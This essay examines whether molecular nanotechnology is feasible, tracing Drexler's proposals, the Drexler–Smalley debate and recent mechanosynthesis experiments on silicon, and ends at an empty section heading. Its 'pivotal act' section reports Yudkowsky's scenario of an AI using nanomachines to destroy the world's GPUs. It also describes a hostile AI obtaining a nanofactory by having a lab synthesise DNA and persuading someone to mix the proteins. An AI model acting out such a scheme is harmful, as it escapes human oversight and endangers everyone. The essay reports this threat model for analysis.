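# The feasibility of molecular nanotechnology as a tool for an aligned AI

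## What molecular nanotechnology is and why some AI plans rely on it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which machines the size of large molecules would build complex objects by steering chemical reactions to chosen positions. Nobody has built such a system. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out most of the proposal between 1981 and 1992, and scientists have argued over it ever since. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a superhuman AI could develop the technology quickly, and that people who controlled such an AI could use the technology to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

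A chemist normally controls a reaction by choosing the ingredients, solvent and temperature, then lets the molecules collide at random. Drexler's proposal centers on mechanosynthesis, chemical synthesis in which mechanical positioning determines where a bond forms or breaks. The machine does this with a molecular tool, a molecule designed to hold, deliver or remove one atom or small group at a chosen spot. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's comparison of such a tool to a single-shot stapler. The tool has a handle for the machine to grip and carries a load of a few atoms, and the machine replaces the tool after each use. Chemists usually test a proposed tool on a computer first, using density functional theory, the standard approximate method for calculating the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics.

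### The nanotechnology already on sale

Drexler used the word "nanotechnology" for his own proposal in 1986. The word now covers almost any work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into Drexler's proposal as a possible source of catastrophic risk, distinguishes it from other nanotechnology by the programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see. Carbon nanotubes and nanoparticle coatings do not meet that criterion, because factories make them in bulk without anyone choosing where a given atom goes. DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold into a designed shape, comes closer, but it does not produce large objects built to a plan.

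Chip making is the process most likely to be mistaken for molecular nanotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the risks of AI, point out in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that transistor gates in the best commercial chips are less than a hundred atoms across, and that the machines that make them can lay down material one atom thick. But a chip factory works by exposing a whole wafer to light and vapour, which controls the outline and thickness of a region but not the position of each atom inside it. Drexler called this "bulk technology" and included flint-chipping in the same category.

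The shared name also makes funding figures misleading. The 2015 United States budget gave more than $1.5 billion to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards Drexler's goal in that programme.

### From Feynman's small hands to Drexler's factory

Most accounts of molecular nanotechnology begin with a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he made two suggestions that later readers have tended to merge. The first was to build small machines mechanically, in stages. An operator would use remote-controlled hands a quarter of normal size to make a quarter-size lathe and another set of hands a quarter of that size, then repeat the process at each smaller scale. Each set would make ten of the next size down, so after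 six rounds the tools would be about 4,000 times smaller and the operator would have a million lathes. Material would cost next to nothing, since even a billion lathes of that size would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman expected that the operator would have to stop at every stage to improve the tools' precision, and that very small parts would stick together, so that a nut unscrewed from its bolt would not drop off.

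Feynman also suggested arranging atoms one by one. He saw nothing in the laws of physics against it, provided that the arrangement was chemically stable. But his lathes would not reach that scale. A metre-long lathe shrunk 4,000 times is still a quarter of a millimetre long, or roughly a million atoms, and he offered no procedure for getting from there to single atoms. He also joked that by the time his devices worked, chemists would have learned to make any molecule anyway.

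Drexler (1981), then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead proposed in *Molecular engineering* to build upwards from single molecules, using the machinery with which living cells already do this. Engineers would design new proteins that assemble into machines, and those machines would hold reactive molecules in position to build a second generation from compact, strongly bonded parts. The second generation could work without water and at extreme temperatures, where protein fails. This strategy is called bootstrapping, which means using existing tools to build better ones, and repeating the process until the tools can make the target machine.

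He wrote that he was arguing by analogy, much as people accept without proof that a clock could be made out of zirconium. The analogy supports the first step much better than the last. Cells are full of protein machines, including the ribosome, which builds proteins, but nothing in nature resembles the second generation.

Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of his popular 1986 book, calls the second-generation machines assemblers. An assembler is a molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build other structures, possibly including copies of itself. Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", and he expected them to transform the world "within ten to fifty years", or by 2036 at the latest. Most later criticism, including that of the chemist Richard Smalley, was aimed at the breadth of these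 claims. But Drexler had conceded in 1986 that some possible structures would stay out of reach, and he told Open Philanthropy that his mature proposal contains no universal assembler.

*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992), published six years after the popular book, works out how far heat displaces a small part, how often a tool would put an atom in the wrong place, how much energy moving parts would waste, and how to make bearings, gears and computers at this scale. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler claimed that machines would position reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, and that each would perform more than a million operations a second. A system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. Only the last two of the sixteen chapters of *Nanosystems* deal with how to develop such machines from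 ordinary laboratory equipment.

The design had changed too. A free-moving assembler has to find or carry its own materials, power and instructions, and it must be able to carry out every step of building a copy of itself. In the 1992 design, the machines are fixed in place and each does one job. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, small organic molecules enter in solution, and the system sorts them and passes them to mills that each repeat the same bonding step. The mills produce blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms then join the blocks into larger ones, and larger arms join those, through ten stages in all. No single machine can copy itself, although the whole system could make another like it.

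This fixed, enclosed arrangement is called a nanofactory. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* cites a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler on its advantages over microscopic machines that replicate. Drexler now prefers to call the goal "atomically precise manufacturing", which means making products in which every atom has a specified place. Some writers, including Open Philanthropy, use "molecular nanotechnology" only for the 1986 assemblers, but the wider sense covers both assemblers and nanofactories.

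### Bonds, heat and the probe microscope

Drexler wants to leave protein behind because the bonds that hold it in shape are weak. Bond strength is usually measured in electronvolts (eV), and one eV is the energy that an electron gains in crossing a voltage of one volt. In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons, and the bond is strong. Yudkowsky and Soares give a figure of about half an attojoule for two carbon atoms, which is roughly 3 eV. The attractions that fold a protein into shape are more like static cling, and each is at least ten times weaker, so at most 0.3 eV. Heat tends to break both kinds of bond. At room temperature, the typical energy of thermal jostling, which physicists write as *kT* (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature), is about 0.026 eV.

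The chance that thermal motion will concentrate an energy *E* in one spot falls exponentially with *E*, as e^(−*E*/*kT*). For 0.3 eV, the chance is about one in 100,000. Atoms in a molecule vibrate about ten trillion times a second, so a single weak bond of that strength would break about a hundred million times a second. A protein keeps its shape only because many such bonds act together. For a carbon–carbon bond, the chance is about one in 10^52, so at the same rate of vibration, heat alone would not be expected to break the bond in the lifetime of the universe.

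This is why the designs in *Nanosystems* rely on diamondoid materials. In this debate, "diamondoid" means a stiff solid with a dense network of covalent bonds, such as diamond, though chemists use the word for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. The strong bonds also hold a carbon atom bonded in the wrong place. A stiff part still vibrates with heat, even at temperatures too low to break its bonds.

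Today's closest instrument to an assembler's arm is the scanning probe microscope, which uses a very fine probe to image and move single atoms. One type, the scanning tunnelling microscope, brings a metal tip within about a nanometre of a surface and applies a small voltage, which drives a tiny current across the gap. The current changes roughly tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre change in the gap's width. As the tip sweeps back and forth, a controller raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and the record of these movements is an atom-by-atom map of the surface.

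When the tip moves closer, it can drag an atom across the surface. In 1989, researchers at IBM used this method to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so they could slide the atoms into place without making or breaking covalent bonds, which mechanosynthesis has to do.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, uses nanotechnology to show how much an AI would have to do to make the world safe from other AIs. In his scenario, one developer builds an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what its operators intend. Rivals follow within a year or two, and any of them may build an AI that kills everybody. The first developer therefore needs what he calls a pivotal act, a single action that would lastingly end the danger of someone building a catastrophic AI. His usual example,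 given in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI, using nanomachines that find them across the world. He says he does not advocate this. He calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that the task demands, and he chose it because he thinks people are unwilling to discuss any real candidate, so he needed an example he could disown.

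Yudkowsky says he chose nanotechnology in particular because others have already worked out, in some detail, lower bounds on what it could do, and he thinks those bounds are clearly within physical reach. He says this in a passage about a hostile AI that sends DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and so obtains its first nanofactory. He therefore uses nanotechnology to gauge both how dangerous a powerful AI would be and how powerful a useful one must be. He concludes that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. He adds that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, because each attempt would cost too much, so its abilities and its good behaviour would both have to carry over from easier training.

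### Four separate questions

Yudkowsky uses the GPU-burning machines as a yardstick. A plan that relied on them would need them to work, and calling nanotechnology "feasible" can mean any of four things.

One question is whether physics allows molecular nanotechnology. Feynman's remark that no law forbids arranging atoms one by one addresses this question, as do most of the calculations in *Nanosystems*. But physical possibility alone says little about whether something can be built in practice. A flawless one-kilogram sphere of diamond breaks no law of nature and is easy to describe on paper, as Yudkowsky and Soares remark, but making one is much harder.

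Developing molecular nanotechnology from present tools would require a chain of machines, each able to build the next. Open Philanthropy reports two places to start, a "soft" route through proteins and DNA and a "hard" route through probe microscopes. The specialists it interviewed disagreed about which was more promising.

How quickly an AI could find the route to molecular nanotechnology depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess that it is mostly thinking and that the testing need not take long. *AGI Ruin* moves from lower bounds on what finished nanomachines could do to the claim that an AI could obtain them by email. But how well a machine would perform once it existed has little bearing on how long the first one would take to build.

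It is unclear whether people could safely rely on molecular nanotechnology. They would have to commit to it before it existed, trust designs they might be unable to check, and release the results into a world that no laboratory test fully reproduces. Even if an AI were right about the chemistry and fast at the research, its operators could still have good reason to refuse to go ahead.

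## The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The best-known argument over whether molecular nanotechnology is physically possible ran from 2001 to 2003. Drexler's opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes. Smalley held that a machine could never steer reactions as an assembler would have to. He first argued that the machine's "fingers" would be too big and too sticky. When Drexler replied that assemblers have no such fingers, Smalley moved to an argument about enzymes and water. Neither argument proves that assemblers are impossible. But Smalley also doubted that many reactions would work reliably under mechanical control, and Drexler's letters don't settle that.

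Money explains much of the bad temper in the exchange. Smalley had spent a decade campaigning for a national nanotechnology programme, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that he believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support for it. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had brought those dangers to a wide audience with an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. Smalley responded in a government report, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, by calling nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". Drexler's side thought the programme had excluded his goal on false grounds. In *Is the Revolution Real?*, the Foresight Institute complained that none of some two dozen talks at the programme's 2003 conference dealt with it. Smalley may have insisted that the machines could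 never be built because calling them very difficult to build would hardly have calmed the public.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), but he had made a milder form of it at least four years earlier. Bishop (1997), in *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, quotes him as granting that Drexler's robot assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometre. He was worried about the cubic nanometre around the spot where a bond forms.

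The energy of the atoms in that space depends on the positions of all of them. Each atom can move in three directions, so describing the positions of ten atoms takes thirty numbers. Chemists picture the energy as a landscape with that many dimensions, where stable molecules are valleys and a reaction is a path over a pass from one valley to another. Several passes may lead out of the same valley, some to unwanted products, and a machine that fixes the position of one atom sets only three of the thirty numbers.

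In the passage that Bishop quotes, Smalley concluded that a "universal assembler" faced at least one fatal problem. By 2001 he had widened the conclusion. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied out the main passages for a mailing list, including the sentence "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." The fat-fingers argument for this runs as follows:

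1. Whether the intended bond forms depends on the position of every atom near the reaction site, usually five to 15 of them.
2. A machine that is to guarantee the product must therefore control all of those atoms.
3. It can control an atom only by holding it with a finger.
4. Fingers are made of atoms too, and the site is about a nanometre across, so the fingers will not fit.
5. Therefore no machine can guarantee the product.

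The sticky-fingers argument is shorter:

1. A finger that can hold an atom must attract it.
2. To place the atom, the finger has to release it at exactly the right spot.
3. The attraction will often prevent this.
4. Therefore a machine will often fail to place its atom.

Nobody in the debate claimed that the fingers would fit. A cubic nanometre of diamond contains only about 176 atoms, so a space that size has no room for fifteen fingers and the molecules they are supposed to hold. The weak step in the argument is the claim that every atom needs its own finger.

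Drexler and seven colleagues attacked that step in a reply that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing posted later in 2001. Freitas and Merkle, two of the eight, restated the case in 2004. Many reactions involve only two molecules, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings up the other. The remaining atoms need no fingers because their own bonds hold them in place. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment by Ho and Lee, who used a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom on a cold silver surface. If the space around a tip proved too cramped, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk by ordinary methods, and the machine would only have to join them.

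Smalley returned to the point in 2003 and argued that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, since each block has more atoms to control. But he gave no reason why the bonds that hold a molecule together in a flask would fail when the molecule is attached to a tip. A very reactive molecule may rearrange itself as it reacts, and chemists would have to check for that case by case, but this doesn't mean that each atom needs its own finger.

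Stickiness is a real difficulty for some tools. A tool can let go only if, at the right moment, its load is bonded more strongly to the product than to the tool. The Foresight Institute describes one way to arrange this, worked out by Merkle and a colleague. Their tool ends in a carbon atom attached by a double bond. The machine lowers the tool until this carbon bonds to a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, a step with no energy barrier. It then twists the tool 90 degrees. A double bond consists of a strong bond along the line between two atoms and a weaker one formed by electron clouds that overlap side by side. The twist moves those clouds out of line, which breaks the weaker bond. The machine then pulls the tool away, breaking the remaining bond and leaving the carbon atom on the surface.

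That was a quantum-mechanical calculation, and the most directly relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026. Still, Smalley had called stickiness "fundamental" while claiming only that it would "often" prevent release. That leaves room for tools designed to avoid the problem, and one workable tool is enough to show that it is not fundamental.

Freitas and Merkle's preferred counterexample is the ribosome. If fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems, they would stop any machine that builds molecules by positioning their parts, yet ribosomes build proteins this way in every living cell. I think this shows that the problems aren't fundamental.

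The ribosome is much weaker evidence that a machine could build diamond. It repeats one kind of reaction, linking amino acids into a chain, and evolution has had billions of years to shape the surroundings of that reaction. Freitas and Merkle say it is unclear why the same approach should work for no other class of material. That is a fair challenge to someone who claims impossibility, but it is not evidence that the approach would work for another class.

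### The open letters of 2003

In an open letter to Smalley on 16 April 2003, Drexler mocked the many-fingered device as a straw man with "Smalley fingers", which proposed assemblers "neither have nor need". He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, which the National Research Council carried out in 2006. He also reminded Smalley of his own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

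The straw-man charge is fair if the target is *Nanosystems* or the 1981 paper, but less fair if it is the popular book, whose sweeping promises could easily lead a reader to picture a machine that grabs any atom and puts it anywhere.

Eleven weeks later, having received only a promise to reply, Drexler wrote again. *Toward closure* (Drexler, 2003) set three of Smalley's statements side by side. In 1999 Smalley had told the US Senate that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". In March 2003 he told a presidential advisory council that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time, "with molecular perfection". Drexler read the last statement as an apparent retraction, but Smalley was at least as likely to have been speaking loosely about any chemistry that gives a perfect product.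 Drexler's letter contains the distinction that would have cleared this up, which is that a chemist controls where each atom ends up in the product without gripping each atom on the way there.

### Enzymes and water

Smalley's answer appeared on 1 December 2003 in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. The magazine reprinted Drexler's April letter, followed by a reply from Smalley, a response from Drexler and a closing letter from Smalley. Smalley began by apologising for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology.

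He then took up Drexler's comparison with enzymes. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular reaction by holding the molecules in a pocket shaped to fit them. Smalley agreed that a tool of this sort could do precise chemistry, but he thought that the concession would cost Drexler most of the materials he wanted to build with. Across his two letters, the argument is this:

1. Pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. To get the right one, a machine needs a group of surrounding atoms that guides the molecules, which is to say something very like an enzyme.
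2. Any such tool needs a liquid to work in, and for known enzymes the liquid is water.
3. Nobody can make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium with tools that work only in water.
4. Therefore an assembler could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

Smalley wrote that if Drexler had some dry alternative in mind, it belonged to "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

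Drexler responded that his factories contain no enzymes and need no solvent. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and positioning devices bring the molecules together. They keep apart molecules that should not react, which prevents most side reactions. The machine can also hold two molecules at the best angle while thermal vibration knocks them together more than a trillion times a second. Where a reaction depends on its surroundings, the designer can fix chemical groups next to the reaction site to act as a solvent or catalyst would.

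This was an answer in outline, but Smalley had asked for chemistry, and Drexler devoted much of his letter to factories, systems engineering and national security. The magazine printed a picture of the carbon-placing reaction that Merkle had studied, but Drexler never explained it to Smalley step by step. Smalley replied that Drexler had gone back to "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". He also treated the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which was not a valid inference.

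Known chemistry contradicts Smalley's claim about water. The Foresight Institute pointed to 1984 work by Zaks and Klibanov, who found that enzymes that normally work in water can also work in organic solvents. Some enzymes act on vapours with no liquid present. *Graphene oxide enabled long-term enzymatic transesterification in an anhydrous gas flux* dates the earliest study of such gas-phase reactions to 1969, but progress since has been very slow and industry has never used them.

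But the Foresight Institute went too far in calling Smalley's statement "simply false", because an enzyme in a dry solvent usually carries some water with it. *Lipase catalysis in organic solvents*, a review of enzymes that act on fats, says that a few layers of water molecules are needed around the protein. Two protein-cutting enzymes, chymotrypsin and subtilisin, need only 40 to 60 water molecules each, according to *Do Ionic Liquids Exhibit the Required Characteristics to Dissolve, Extract, Stabilize, and Purify Proteins?*, which is just enough to wet the charged or polar patches on the surface. *Supercritical Carbon Dioxide and Its Potential as a Life-Sustaining Solvent* notes that most enzymes also become less active outside water. So natural enzymes can work without being immersed in water, but they are a poor model for the completely dry tools in *Nanosystems*. Even a few dozen water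 molecules could spoil a reaction that uses a bare, highly reactive carbon atom.

Chemistry without enzymes provides better evidence against Smalley. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at a surface and leave a solid film. Drexler's letter lists metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes among the products of this and other established methods. Smalley's own fullerenes first appeared in carbon vapour produced by firing a laser at graphite in a stream of helium. These processes make the kinds of material that he said water-based tools could not, but they do not let anyone choose the site of each reaction, because the growing crystal or cage determines where the next atom fits. Ho and Lee did choose the site, in a vacuum, though for only one small molecule at a time. Controlled synthesis therefore does not require a liquid, but it is still unclear how far dry, site-by-site control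 can extend.

Drexler and Smalley were closer than their letters suggest on whether reactions need help from surrounding atoms. Drexler had written in 1994 that mechanosynthesis could use tools with "enzyme-like reaction environments", so he accepted that some reactions would need this help and denied only that it required a liquid.

In June 2004 Drexler wrote to the magazine again, in a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). He said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusion, but none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Some correspondents had argued instead that thermodynamics might forbid such precise manufacturing. Drexler answered that the same reasoning would rule out crystals and living things. Drexler had a stake in the dispute, but his report that he had found no support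 for the water claim fits the chemistry. Chemists may still have had other, better reasons for agreeing with Smalley.

### Reliability, the first machine and scale

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was sceptical of molecular manufacturing but won funding to test its basic steps in the laboratory. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his view that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and made flawed objections to the physical chemistry, despite raising other important criticisms. Moriarty thought the choice of materials in *Nanosystems* was careful and clever, but he objected to the claim that the same methods would extend to practically every element in the periodic table.

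Smalley's best point in his closing letter was a reply to Drexler's claim that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer must change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable conditions and targets would be anything but "a very, very short list". A rigid tool can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so the machine directly controls only six numbers. The positions of the atoms around the reaction site also depend on how those atoms interact, and only some reactions will reliably give the intended product. There is no general principle for telling which, so chemists have to work through the candidates one at a time.

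The standard they would have to meet is severe. If an unwanted reaction has to cross an energy barrier Δ*E* higher than that of the wanted one, then, all else being equal, it happens about e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*) times as often. At room temperature, a difference of 0.12 eV keeps errors to about one in a hundred, which is good for most chemistry done in flasks. But a diamond block a thousandth of a millimetre across, the size that the mills in Drexler's factory would produce, contains roughly 176 billion atoms. If the machine placed each atom separately, keeping errors to an average of one per block would require a difference of about 0.67 eV at every step. Drexler claimed that suitably chosen reactants would allow a million steps a second "with the reliability of digital switching operations in a computer", and he planned for spare parts to take over from failed ones. *Nanosystems* contained the supporting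 analysis. In 2005 Moriarty complained that nobody had yet done even the most basic experiment, which was to pull a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface with a tool. Ho and Lee had bonded one molecule to one atom on a metal, but that is little evidence about error rates on diamond.

The letters also did not explain how to build the first machine. Smalley asked where the enzyme-like tools would come from, and how the machine would recognise a damaged one and replace it. Drexler again proposed bootstrapping, beginning with molecular machines that work in solution. Smalley's limits on what water-based tools can make therefore apply to the earliest machines, though not to the finished factory. At some point a water-based machine has to make the parts of a dry one, and neither man discussed that step.

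Scale received still less attention. Smalley had imagined an assembler that placed up to a billion atoms a second, and Drexler's side objected that *Nanosystems* assumed a million. At the slower rate, one machine would need about 19 billion years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, so any useful factory needs an enormous number of machines and a way to make them. Drexler told Smalley that his nanofactories could build more nanofactories and contained no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Smalley's last letter was still about the nanobots, and in it he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described a talk to some 700 Houston schoolchildren, who had been invited beforehand to write essays on the topic "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Hundreds did, and Smalley read the top 30 and found that most of those writers were deeply worried about self-copying robots.

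Moriarty doubted that anyone could extend atom-by-atom construction to large objects in arbitrary materials. He hoped that by 2040 a computer could build nanostructures on instruction, without a human operator handling the details.

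## Placing atoms by mechanical force

In 2005, 24 years after Drexler's proposal, Moriarty complained that nobody had pulled a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface with a tool. Mechanosynthesis on diamond then existed only in calculations. The experiments that have since succeeded used silicon. Since December 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has reported removing single hydrogen atoms from silicon by mechanical force, placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites, and bonding more carbon to those pairs. Its best-controlled reactions succeed in more than nine attempts out of ten, which is enough to make a pattern of eight or eighteen carbon atoms but far too unreliable to make a machine part.

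### One step, from approach to withdrawal

CBN's main tool is a molecule built around a rigid cage of nine carbon atoms and one germanium atom. Three legs fasten the cage to a surface. The germanium atom, on the side away from the legs, carries the load: two carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a cap to stop them reacting too early. To place the carbon pair on silicon, the operator goes through this cycle:

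1. Raise the voltage to knock off the iodine atom. The outer carbon atom now has an unpaired electron, which makes it highly reactive.
2. Line the tool up with the chosen silicon atom and set the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
3. Bring the tool and the surface together until the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon atom.
4. Pull them apart. The carbon pair now has a bond at each end, one to the tool and one to the surface, and the pull stretches every bond along this line until something breaks.
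5. Take a new image to find out what broke.

If the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, the carbon pair stays on the surface. If the new bond between carbon and silicon breaks, the pair stays on the tool and the surface is as it was before. The silicon atom may also come out of the crystal and leave with the tool.

The outcome depends largely on the strengths of these bonds. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, calculated energies of 5.21 eV for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.18 eV for the carbon–silicon bond. The bonds between a silicon atom and its neighbours in the crystal are much weaker, at 2.2 to 2.6 eV each, but three of them hold the atom, and breaking all three at once would take 6.5 to 7.8 eV. The silicon atom comes out easily only if they break one after another, which depends on where the atoms sit and how the tool moves.

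When two bonds in a line bear the same pull, the one that can withstand less force breaks first. The force a bond can withstand depends on both the total energy needed to break it and how steeply its energy rises as it stretches.

A designer who wants the load to stay behind should therefore attach it to the tool by a bond that is clearly easier to break than the new one. By calculation, CBN's germanium tool has no such margin. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) calculated 5.20 eV for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.14 eV for the carbon–silicon bond, which slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool. In their experiments, however, the carbon stayed on the surface nearly every time. This kind of calculation can't reliably resolve a difference of 0.06 eV, so when two bonds are this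 close, chemists have to test the reaction experimentally.

### Diamond on the computer, silicon in the laboratory

Since IBM's team published its xenon letters in 1990, physicists using probes to move atoms have mostly moved them sideways across a surface. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the tip in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, a review of two decades of work in Moriarty's group at Nottingham. When a tip gives blurred or doubled images, microscopists commonly push it into the surface to rearrange the atoms at its end, and repeat this until the tip improves. Lowering a tip to pick up or put down an atom can rearrange its end in the same way, so the operator may lose a good tip by using it.

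A few groups managed vertical transfers anyway. In 2003 Oyabu and colleagues removed chosen silicon atoms from a silicon surface by pressing on them gently with a force microscope, which measures the force on its tip. In 2008 Sugimoto and colleagues swapped atoms between a microscope tip and a surface of tin and silicon, writing patterns of silicon atoms into the tin. Each swap left the tip ready for another. Alonso Perez and colleagues admire this work but point out that it relies on a fortunate match between those two elements. In 2017 two groups, one of them led by Taleana Huff and Robert Wolkow, transferred single hydrogen atoms from a tip to silicon atoms that lacked one, which the Nottingham group had tried and failed to do.

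Freitas and Merkle, meanwhile, aimed to build diamond from the start. Their Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s with a plan to have programmable mechanosynthesis running in parallel by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030. Nearly everything it published was a calculation. In a typical example, David Mann and colleagues used density functional theory to calculate whether a tool could place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool held the pair between two germanium atoms, in the hope that the pair would detach easily.

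In the calculation, the approach went well because bonding the pair to the diamond released about 3 eV. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the pair behind required about 5 eV of work, more than pulling the pair back off the diamond. In simulations of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to deposit the pair four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation by the collaboration, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The first study also found that two tools would fuse if their loads touched, and that one tool could strip hydrogen atoms from another, spoiling its own load.

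Moriarty criticised this proposal in 2004, during a long debate with Chris Phoenix. He thought even this one reaction was close to impossible in practice, and he could not see how the operator would find one molecular tool with another, as one stage required. In his experience, many experiments ended when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. This is Smalley's "sticky finger" problem, but as a practical difficulty in the laboratory rather than a law of nature.

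He joined the collaboration anyway, and his group was the only one in it to attempt experiments. Ten months of work on diamond, starting in 2008, produced a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Most of the trouble was practical. Heating silicon to about 1,200 °C with an electric current can leave it with large, clean, flat terraces, and an operator can repair a tip by pushing it into the silicon. Diamond surfaces take far more work to prepare, and diamond is too hard to repair a tip on, so each time the tip went bad, the group had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. These problems don't arise in calculations, which start with every atom of the tool in its proper place.

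The group switched to silicon, where IEEE Spectrum reported that prospects were rather better. Atoms at a silicon surface join up in pairs called dimers, and each dimer tilts, with one atom higher than the other. At about 5 K (kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero) and with no voltage applied, the group could pull on a dimer with the tip and make it tilt the other way. In hundreds of attempts, they never flipped one dimer in the surface's usual pattern without also flipping a neighbour. The force alone was enough to rearrange covalently bonded atoms at a chosen spot, but the group did not add or remove any atoms.

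### Turning the microscope upside down

According to Alonso Perez and colleagues, John Pethica, a pioneer of force microscopy, once told a meeting that all probe microscopists share a guilty secret, which is that they have stacks of images they cannot explain because they do not know the shape of the tip that made them. The problem is worse for mechanosynthesis, because the end of the tip is one of the reactants.

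CBN got round this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund the company, and its authors include Freitas, Merkle and Huff. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual sharp metal tip with a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating the pyramid at 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts its point into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. Below it is another piece of silicon with a thin scattering of tool molecules, many of them standing upright on their legs.

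As the pyramid passes over an upright molecule, the molecule acts as a tip and images the terrace above it. The terrace is also the building site. When one molecule has delivered its load, the operator moves the pyramid over to the next, which can image the result and then carry out another reaction at the same spot. Because the molecules all have the same design, the operator knows what is on both sides of the gap. The tools are also no longer difficult to find, because each upright molecule shows up in a scan as a separate image of the terrace. Molecules that have landed badly give poor images, and the operator ignores them.

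The microscope runs at 4.4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, in a chamber that reaches pressures below 3 × 10^-10 millibars, less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. The cold stops the molecules from drifting, and the vacuum keeps stray gas from reacting with the surfaces and tools.

For the first experiment, the team coated the terrace with hydrogen and tried to remove one chosen hydrogen atom. Once its iodine cap is gone, the tool binds hydrogen about 2 eV more strongly than silicon does. When the tool is farther away, a barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the atom on the silicon, and at 4.4 K, where *kT* is less than 0.0004 eV, the atom has too little thermal energy to cross it. The team calculated that the barrier shrinks as the tool approaches and then vanishes, so the operator can start the reaction by moving the tool closer.

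In the attempt that Barrera and colleagues describe in detail, the operator first brought the two sides 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer, drew back and took an image. The image showed no change, so the operator repeated the process, going 50 picometres deeper each time. At 350 picometres, a bright spot appeared on the terrace where the hydrogen had been. The tool's own imaging changed at the same moment, as expected if its end now carried a hydrogen atom. The team removed a single hydrogen atom in this way in 27 of 28 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent, but the basic step that Moriarty had asked for clearly works on silicon.

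### Carbon pairs and carbon chains

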